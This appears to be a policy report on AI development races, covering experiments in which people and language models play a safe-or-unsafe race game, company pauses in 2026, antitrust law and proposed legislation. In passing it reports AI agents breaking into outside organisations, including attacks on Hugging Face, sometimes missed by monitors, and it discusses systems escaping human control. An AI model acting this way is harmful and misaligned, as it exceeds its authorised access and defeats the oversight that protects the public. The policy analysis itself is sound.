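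Publishing the scores was still a concession, since it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. It also makes a limited trial possible without agreement on a cap. Each month, every company could let its evaluator run a common perplexity test on its best internal model, along with tests of finished abilities to catch gains from later training. The evaluators could report both results to the other members immediately. If the scores predicted danger poorly, the members would learn this before basing an agreement on them.

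## Keeping the promise when a rival moves ahead

A company that watches its rivals closely will sometimes learn that one has pulled ahead. Its managers must then decide, perhaps within days, whether to keep holding back while customers and investors compare the two companies' models. Game theory describes what rational firms would do, but people under pressure may act differently.

### How people played an AI race

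Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited volunteers online and paired them. Each person ran an imaginary company racing the other's to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, while safe development earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 points, while safe development earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them.

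The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules make a little cheating very attractive. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always play safe, each gets 59 points. If one takes a single unsafe step, that player has a 90% chance of keeping the whole prize, so their expected payoff rises to about 99. But if both take risks in every round, each can expect only about 7.

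Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The difference in safe play between the 60% and 90% groups was close to zero, perhaps because someone who takes only one or two risks faces similar odds in both.

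They added the 10% group later. Its members took about a third of a standard deviation more risk than the other two groups, though the difference was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regression estimates indicate more risk-taking at 10%.

### What went with unsafe choices

With their main predictions refuted, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They ran a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. It estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe choice (the chance of choosing unsafe development divided by the chance of choosing safe development). The estimates below come from the fullest version of this regression.

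| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe choice multiplied by | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival played unsafe in the last round and the player did not | 0.607 | 1.8 | p = 0.002 |
| The player is one step further ahead, after a round in which both played safe | −0.296 | 0.74 | p = 0.048 |
| The player chose unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.2 | p below 0.1 |
| Maximum risk of 60% instead of 10% | −0.132 | 0.88 | Not significant |
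| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 | 0.83 | Not significant |

A player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing unsafe would have about a 65% chance after the rival played unsafe. Being two steps behind has a similar effect if both players played safe in the last round.

That proviso weakens the claim in the paper's title. If the player's own last move was unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and each extra step ahead raises the odds of another unsafe choice by about a fifth. In a simpler regression without these interactions, leaders took slightly more risks overall. This may be partly because players who take risks often get ahead and then keep taking them. The effect of falling behind after a safe round is also no longer statistically significant when the regression leaves out the first move.

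The evidence for a response to a rival's last move is stronger, but also inconclusive. In the kind of regression Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). They also warn against reading any of these estimates as causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Even the fullest regression predicts individual choices poorly.

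The game's rules encouraged trailing players to take risks. A player who finished second faced no risk, so unsafe steps could hurt a trailing player only if they helped that player win. An accident at a real AI company could harm everyone, whatever the company's position in the race. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. The players had made no safety promises, so none of them had a reputation to lose by speeding up.

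### The leader who waits

In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, the leader waits for its rival to catch up. Some play in the experiment resembled this. After a safe round, leaders took fewer risks and followers took more, which would narrow the gap.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader must tolerate a follower's speed until the follower catches up. But in the experiment, players played unsafely more often in the round after a rival's unsafe move, and being ahead did little to weaken that response.

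The experiment isn't a fair test of the equilibrium, since a leader who waited gave up half of the prize, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's example the leader gained by waiting. But together they suggest that an agreement that expects the leader to wait should state how far the follower may go and by when. If Cedar's agreement with Dogwood lets Dogwood train models up to Cedar's declared level until 1 June, Cedar's managers can tell catching up from a breach. Without those terms, they may respond to both in the same way.

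### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a larger group, including Domingos and Han, repeated the race with AI models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human volunteers over the first five rounds. The volunteers played unsafe 56% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's models ranged from 73% to 83%.

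Players with similar averages played differently. A clustering program sorted the games into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players. The human results reuse the original data, so they don't independently confirm the first experiment.

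In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described an executive with a strong taste for risk, the model played unsafe more often when it was leading (63%) than when it was last (50%).

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Giving it a card with the arithmetic for the current round raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the rules hadn't changed.

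These results give drafters a strong reason not to rely on simulated companies to test a commitment before asking real ones to sign it. The choice of model and a sentence in the prompt could determine whether the commitment appeared to hold.

### What developers held back in 2026, and what they released

In 2026, OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments. OpenAI has said that such a halt put it at a competitive disadvantage.

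On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's delay to its next model is the best documented case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights before it trained the next generation. He denied that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January.

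The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Amodei said that holding models back had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story.

Anthropic used the time for safety and security work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic was training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei conceded that it would make up for some of the delay.

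Research that continues during a delay may make up for most of the lost time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research. He thinks the actual figure is slightly higher. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer pause, and his estimate depends on an uncertain forecasting model. Still, the number of weeks a company announces can greatly overstate how much it slows down. Under the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company always kept to it.

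Meanwhile, all the leading companies kept releasing products. The dates below come from KTVU, Tech Trenches, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker, the only source here for the Google models, is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals.

| Date in 2026 | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
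| 22 September | | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 7 and 8 October | | Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI: start of a global rollout of a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT. Google: a workplace agent |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google: four Gemini 4 models, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses to investors that it has delayed pretraining by more than a month | |
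| 9 November | | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay until January and the hold on general releases | |

The dates don't show that one company took advantage of another's slowdown. Google may have planned its four models long before Anthropic delayed anything, and Anthropic may have settled on 28 September for Sonnet 5.5 without knowing that OpenAI was about to stop Astra. To show that one company's move caused another's, we would need to know what the second company had planned beforehand.

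There is some evidence that companies can hold back when a rival moves ahead. According to Google, Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents when it came out on 18 November. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced that it was still waiting. But Anthropic had released two new models only three weeks before that announcement, so it had new products to sell while it waited.

Earlier in the year Anthropic gave up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is his own estimate, and he published it in October, when critics were attacking the company. The delay suggests that Anthropic can tolerate losing ground, though we can't tell how it would have acted if a rival had released a model equal to Mythos in March.

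### Pressure from investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. Investors valued the company at $2 trillion on the first day and at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. A chief executive in that position might expect a delay to make matters worse.

The shares instead closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also known about the delay for a month, since Anthropic had disclosed it in the prospectus for the share sale.

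Anthropic set a useful precedent when it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A company that gives this warning before investors buy is in a stronger position to hold a model back later, since they can't reasonably claim they expected it to match every rival's release. The disclosure also partly answers the complaint that outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

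A company can avoid some of this pressure by staying private. Altman suggested in September that OpenAI might postpone its own share sale to concentrate on safety, according to International Business Times Australia.

### Pressure from customers and staff

Customers notice a late model more readily than a better safeguard. OpenAI argued in its 30 November response to Amodei that, without common standards, a cautious company will lose out to competitors that ignore the risks. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't explain what should happen to companies that break such standards.

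There is little public evidence of how many customers leave when a company delays a model. A company can still prepare for a delay by not promising customers a release date, and by reserving the right in large contracts to postpone a model or withdraw a feature for safety reasons. Otherwise its sales staff will have made promises that conflict with its safety framework, and customers will legally enforce only the sales promises.

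Competition for recruits can also push companies toward safety. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Zvi worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they will fit in, which would give the other company a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. The tactic also works too slowly to help a manager who has to respond to a rival's release this week, though it may change what the rival does next year.

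### Pressure from governments

A government can act as a regulator, critic or customer to punish a company for restraint. Anthropic has dealt with the government as both critic and customer. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to capture regulators. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the quarrel was about how the technology would develop.

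Anthropic also lost business because of its dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it stuck to its rule under pressure. OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge, because its quick deal with the department doesn't prove that it accepted terms Anthropic had refused. Someone would have to compare the limits in the two companies' contracts, including who decides whether a use breaks them.

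Neither the US nor the Chinese government has rewarded restraint. In September, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A company that pauses can therefore expect political criticism at home and no matching pause in China, and its managers should assume both when they decide how long they can wait.

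### A procedure for pausing together

In all the cases of 2026, the company that stopped did so alone, and its rivals had no agreed response. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
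3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related activities too.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused activities only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

The third step deals with the pressure described above, because a company that finds a danger no longer has to watch its rivals advance while it works on a solution. This should make companies more willing to look for dangers and admit to them.

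Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the companies stop.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely weakness when a rival is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never hear of the failed test |
| Agreement | A collective promise to pause under set conditions | Each company can dispute whether the conditions apply |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | The companies can replace an auditor that fails too many models |
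| Law | A legal duty to test and to pause | Developers in other countries may not be covered |

The first three versions may break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett treat as a serious obstacle.

The events of 2026 offer a rough test of the trigger. KTVU lists four developers that disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. If each disclosure had started a six-week pause for all four developers, or restarted one already under way, they would have been paused for all but two days between 21 July and 30 October.

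Some people would welcome that outcome, but few companies would sign an agreement likely to produce it. A narrower trigger would help, such as a break-in that the model attempted without instructions or that the developer's monitors missed. The agreement should also limit the pause to the activity that caused the problem. If a model misbehaved while being trained to hack, rivals might stop that kind of training but continue their work on medicine.

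The same list shows how the third step could fail. Google disclosed its May break-ins in September, and only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Under a coordinated scheme, the other developers would not have known for those four months that they were supposed to stop. The agreement needs a reporting deadline measured in days and an assessor inside each company who can report an incident if its managers don't.

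### The developer close behind

The scheme does not specify what should happen to a developer close behind the one whose model failed. Suppose Alder is two months ahead of Birch when Alder's model fails a test. The pause lasts three months, and the two companies otherwise progress at the same speed.

| Rule for Birch | Position when the pause ends |
|---|---|
| Stop immediately | Alder is still two months ahead |
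| Continue to Alder's level, then stop | The two are level |
| Carry on | Birch is a month ahead |

If Birch has to stop immediately, a danger in Alder's model keeps it in second place, so it may refuse to join. If Birch can carry on, Alder has a strong incentive not to report the failure. Letting Birch catch up and then stop gives Birch a reason to join and resembles the pacing equilibrium, but Alder loses its lead and a second company ends up with a dangerous model.

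The best rule depends on where the danger arises. If the main risk is misuse by customers, Birch can safely catch up, because neither company will release its model until the safeguards are ready. If the model is dangerous during development, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face, Birch should stop immediately. Alder would then have to offer something in return, such as a share of its unused computing power.

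Volunteers in Birch's position were also the most likely to take risks after a safe round. A company catching up under a deadline may cut corners to meet it. The agreement should therefore require Birch to have the same safeguards at each stage as Alder had, and shouldn't penalise Birch for arriving late.

### Who resumes first

The fifth step doesn't specify the order in which companies restart. If each one may resume as soon as it meets the safety threshold, the advantage goes either to the company that solves the problem fastest, which is a good incentive, or to the one that interprets the threshold most loosely. If everyone has to wait for the slowest, a company that is behind can prolong the pause by delaying its safeguards while it works quickly on everything else.

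A compromise is to set one earliest restart date for all the companies and let an outside assessor clear each company separately after that. Suppose Alder is ready after 6 weeks and Birch after 14. Alder would restart 8 weeks before Birch if there were no common date, but only 4 weeks before if the common date were at 10 weeks. Alder should also have to share its solution, which could let Birch restart sooner and make both models safer.

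The common date can't be too late, because developers outside the agreement won't be waiting. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of it. The agreement should state how long a pause can last before the members have to review it. The pause shouldn't end automatically, because that would reward a company for waiting instead of fixing the problem.

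Restarting in small steps would reduce the danger of a new race. In the experiment, players tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and a company that sees a competitor begin a huge training run on the first day may start one too. The members could begin with short runs of a declared size and move to larger ones after the assessors confirm that everyone kept to the limit.

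## Getting permission from competition law, and force from new law

Developers that agree when to stop training and when to start again are also agreeing how quickly to improve the products they sell. Courts and regulators are suspicious of such agreements under competition law, because rivals can use them to give customers less for the same money. Before asking companies to sign an agreement to slow down together, a drafter has to know whether they can lawfully do so. A new statute could remove that doubt and also bind companies that would never sign.

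### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply one of two tests, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

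A joint pause could fall under the stricter test. Felstead thinks a scheme like the one in *Coordinated Pausing* could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but he warns that a court could readily treat it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic offence under the Act.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who say that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they still compete on price and quality and have only agreed to contain a hazard, but a court would have to accept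 that distinction.

The features that keep companies in a pacing agreement also make it look more like a cartel. Just as a cartel has to detect cheating and threaten to punish it, a pacing agreement needs evaluators who report each company's progress to its rivals, and a believable threat that the others will race if one breaks away. A plaintiff's lawyer could present both features as proof of a conspiracy, but removing them would leave the agreement open to free-riders.

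The legal risk depends on what the companies decide together.

| What the companies do | Example | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to slow down | Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | Lawful if there is no agreement, even if rivals do the same |
| They adopt a common safety standard | Shared tests, incident reports | Usually the rule of reason; riskier if members use the standard to shut out competitors |
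| They agree how fast to develop | A joint pause, a cap on capability growth, a common restart date | A court may treat it as a restriction on output |

A conditional commitment can make individual decisions more like an agreement. If Alder publishes a pledge to slow down once Birch does, and Birch publishes a matching pledge, a court might treat the pledges as an offer and an acceptance. Alder would be safer if its pledge depended on a fact, such as the size of its lead, rather than on a promise from Birch.

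Felstead finds the same difficulty in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a project that is close to building AGI. But it also promises to assist that project, and it can't do so without the other developer's consent, so the two companies might be agreeing to restrict output.

A shared standard can also become an agreement on how fast companies develop AI. If each company may proceed as soon as an assessor approves its safeguards, the companies can argue that they are still competing to win approval first. A common restart date might help prevent a new race, but it removes some of that competition, so it is harder to defend under competition law.

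### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paid subscribers to those services in the United States. They claim the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

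The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day he published it. They argue that the coordination began earlier, and cite the July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if such agreements control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or even an exemption from antitrust law. American law generally protects companies that petition the government together.

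The public evidence for an agreement looks thin. American courts expect plaintiffs to point to facts that suggest an agreement, since rivals often behave alike without one. Musk's three-word reply set no terms a company could keep or break, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators doesn't limit what OpenAI produces. The July statement also called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and the plaintiffs don't object to such requests.

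Even so, an unlawful agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. When four rivals endorse slower progress on the same day, the plaintiffs have a reason to ask for the companies' private messages, which could reveal much more.

Harm would also be hard to measure. All the leading companies kept releasing products that autumn, and the plaintiffs would have to estimate how much better those products would have been without an agreement. Suppose a court found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for six months. The loss would be $120 million, and antitrust plaintiffs can usually recover three times their loss, or $360 million. The largest developers could pay that, but years of litigation and the exposure of internal emails might deter them more.

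The disputes reported so far have been about procedure. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and seek arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an agreement.

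Developers also face legal pressure to slow down. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) links to news of a separate lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that seeks to stop AI development.

### How developers could get permission

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can prevent cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. He suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models in 2025. Companies that needed to test unreleased models would have had a stronger reason to ask for permission first.

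The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, could publish guidance. Their guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition, but the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead wants the agencies to restore them, with explicit protection for AI safety research. He sees some chance of this because Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

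Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which sets out the department's view of a specific plan. The process would suit an agreement with definite terms, such as a two-week pause after a particular kind of break-in. It takes more work than relying on general guidance, and the companies have to reveal their plan.

Guidance and letters both help companies predict what the agencies will do, but neither stops customers from suing, as the subscribers' lawsuit illustrates. A drafter should therefore treat a favourable letter as useful evidence but shouldn't assume it gives immunity.

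Government officials could also bring the developers together, but their presence doesn't make an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies weren't immune from antitrust law just because officials knew about their scheme or tacitly approved it. AI companies that agree on a pace of development at a White House meeting would also need more than an official's encouragement to be immune.

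The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions threaten national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the agreed plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Using it for an AI slowdown would require the president to see the AI race as a threat to national defence rather than a contribution to it.

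A new statute would give the clearest protection. Felstead describes two existing laws that Congress could adapt:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead would allow one only when a specific danger triggers it, and only through a transparent, time-limited process that outsiders can review.
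- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Congress could extend this exemption to dangerous AI capabilities. It would help companies warn one another, but it wouldn't let them agree to stop.

A draft federal AI bill from June 2026 would extend the cybersecurity law until fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The extension alone would not make a joint pause less risky. An American exemption also would not protect developers in the European Union, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition.

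### What Amodei asked for, and the answer from Washington

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani quotes him. Such a waiver would not necessarily cover a decision to slow down that came out of those conversations.

Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said developers could start building confidence in one another without waiting for an exemption or a law. He is probably right about evaluators, since each company can admit them on its own. His claim is less convincing if he also means an agreed limit on progress.

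Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He said efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why executives would ask for rules that could bankrupt their companies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has investigated OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

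Hawley's objection is serious. An exemption for "safety" could cover an agreement to delay cheaper models or keep out a newcomer, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from a real safety agreement. Felstead's conditions reduce this danger but don't remove it, because someone still has to judge whether the safety reason is genuine. A public agency that sets the pace itself would avoid this difficulty, since there would be no agreement between the companies to judge.

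### Why legislation can reach free-riders

A statute also deals with a problem that an antitrust exemption can't solve. In the four-developer prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer would still be better off carrying on even if all four were allowed to cooperate. A law could impose the penalty needed to change that, even on developers that had refused to sign.

Amodei has asked more of the government as he has become less confident in voluntary promises. In June 2025 he asked only for a national transparency standard. He argued that companies might become less willing to disclose risks as their models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to test models and have the power to block dangerous ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's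 new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compares this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly.

By November he was also asking for limits on speed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wanted to go beyond voluntary steps such as the White House accord because a single company backing out could endanger the public, which is again the weakest-link argument.

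### What developers must already do

Existing laws give the largest developers some common duties, although most of these concern planning and disclosure.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
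| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Decoder groups Illinois' Senate Bill 315 with the Californian and New York measures as a transparency bill that Anthropic supported.

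These rules make it harder for a company to free-ride by publishing nothing. They also turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, because a company must follow the framework it has published. But this gives the company a reason to promise less. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI also keeps two documents. A developer can put modest duties in the legal document and more ambitious promises in the other, which no regulator can enforce.

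The laws also differ greatly in how much they can deter. A $1 million fine is far below the $180 million needed to deter the company that skipped its tests in the earlier example. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

None of the three laws in the table sets a common limit on the pace of AI development or makes a developer wait before using a new model to build the next one. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model it offers in Europe, but this step comes late if the danger arises during training. The American laws leave each company to define the capability thresholds that matter most.

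Congress could also take away some of these duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. aicentral's *Free to Build* (2026) reports that, in exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models.

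Overriding state law in this way, known as preemption, could help or harm restraint, depending on what replaces it. One strict national rule would bind every American developer and be easier to follow than several state rules. A weak national rule that also stopped states from doing more would protect free-riders. Amodei said in November that federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Calvin had earlier complained that Anthropic shared a draft overriding significant parts of state law, which is a reason to read the text of any bill the company supports.

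### Two proposals from the same day

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published his outline for legislation, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Both proposals would tie further progress to better safeguards, but they have different strengths.

| Issue | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Federal law for frontier developers | Shared standards, with no enforcer named |
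| When checks apply | At the start of training, at the start of internal use, and before release | Before progress beyond each capability threshold |
| Who checks | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| Measure of capability | Thresholds that a qualified agency would set | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Grounds for stopping | Unacceptable risk, or capability beyond a threshold without matching safety | Missing safeguards, or AI too far beyond human intelligence |
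| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next | No fixed wait |

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* details Amodei's five principles. Developers would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents. Mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The embedded evaluators would work much like bank examiners. A qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the capability thresholds.

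Amodei prefers those thresholds to a cap on computing power. METR's finding that more computing power didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration supports that choice. But he proposes no values for the thresholds, and one that no model will reach for years would have little effect on today's race.

Altman and Brockman go further by proposing limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI admits that interpreting the standards will require judgement, but doesn't assign that judgement to anyone. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

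Congress could combine the two proposals, since Altman had welcomed federal safety requirements in September. An agency would then enforce the standards and could use OpenAI's measure as one of its tests.

Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every safety rule. If compliance protected them from lawsuits, they would have less reason to deal with a danger the regulator had missed. Zvi agrees but doubts that the reports and tests will constrain a company that wants to get around them. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could too. Regulators could make this harder by running some tests themselves and penalising companies whose reports leave out what those tests find.

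### How much a waiting period would slow development

The wait of 60 to 90 days is the most specific part of Amodei's plan. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which humans play no part, by giving people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. The agency could extend the wait, and safety work could continue during it.

The wait would slow progress by much less than its length suggests, because researchers could still use older models. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days. The previous model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. With no wait, the company does 180 × 2 = 360 days' worth of ordinary research in that period. With a 90-day wait, it does 90 × 1.5 + 90 × 2 = 315 days' worth, a reduction of 12.5%.

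| Research speed with the new model | Reduction from a 60-day wait | Reduction from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8% | 12.5% |
| 5 times | 23% | 35% |

The wait therefore slows development most when a new model would speed it up most, which is also when people most need time to study the model. But the more a model would speed up development, the more tempted a company is to cheat. Since the research happens inside the company, the rule depends on embedded evaluators who can see which models researchers are using.

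A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the rule applies to any model that scores at least 10% higher than the one before. Two successive improvements of 9% would raise the score by about 19% without triggering a wait. To prevent this, the law should compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

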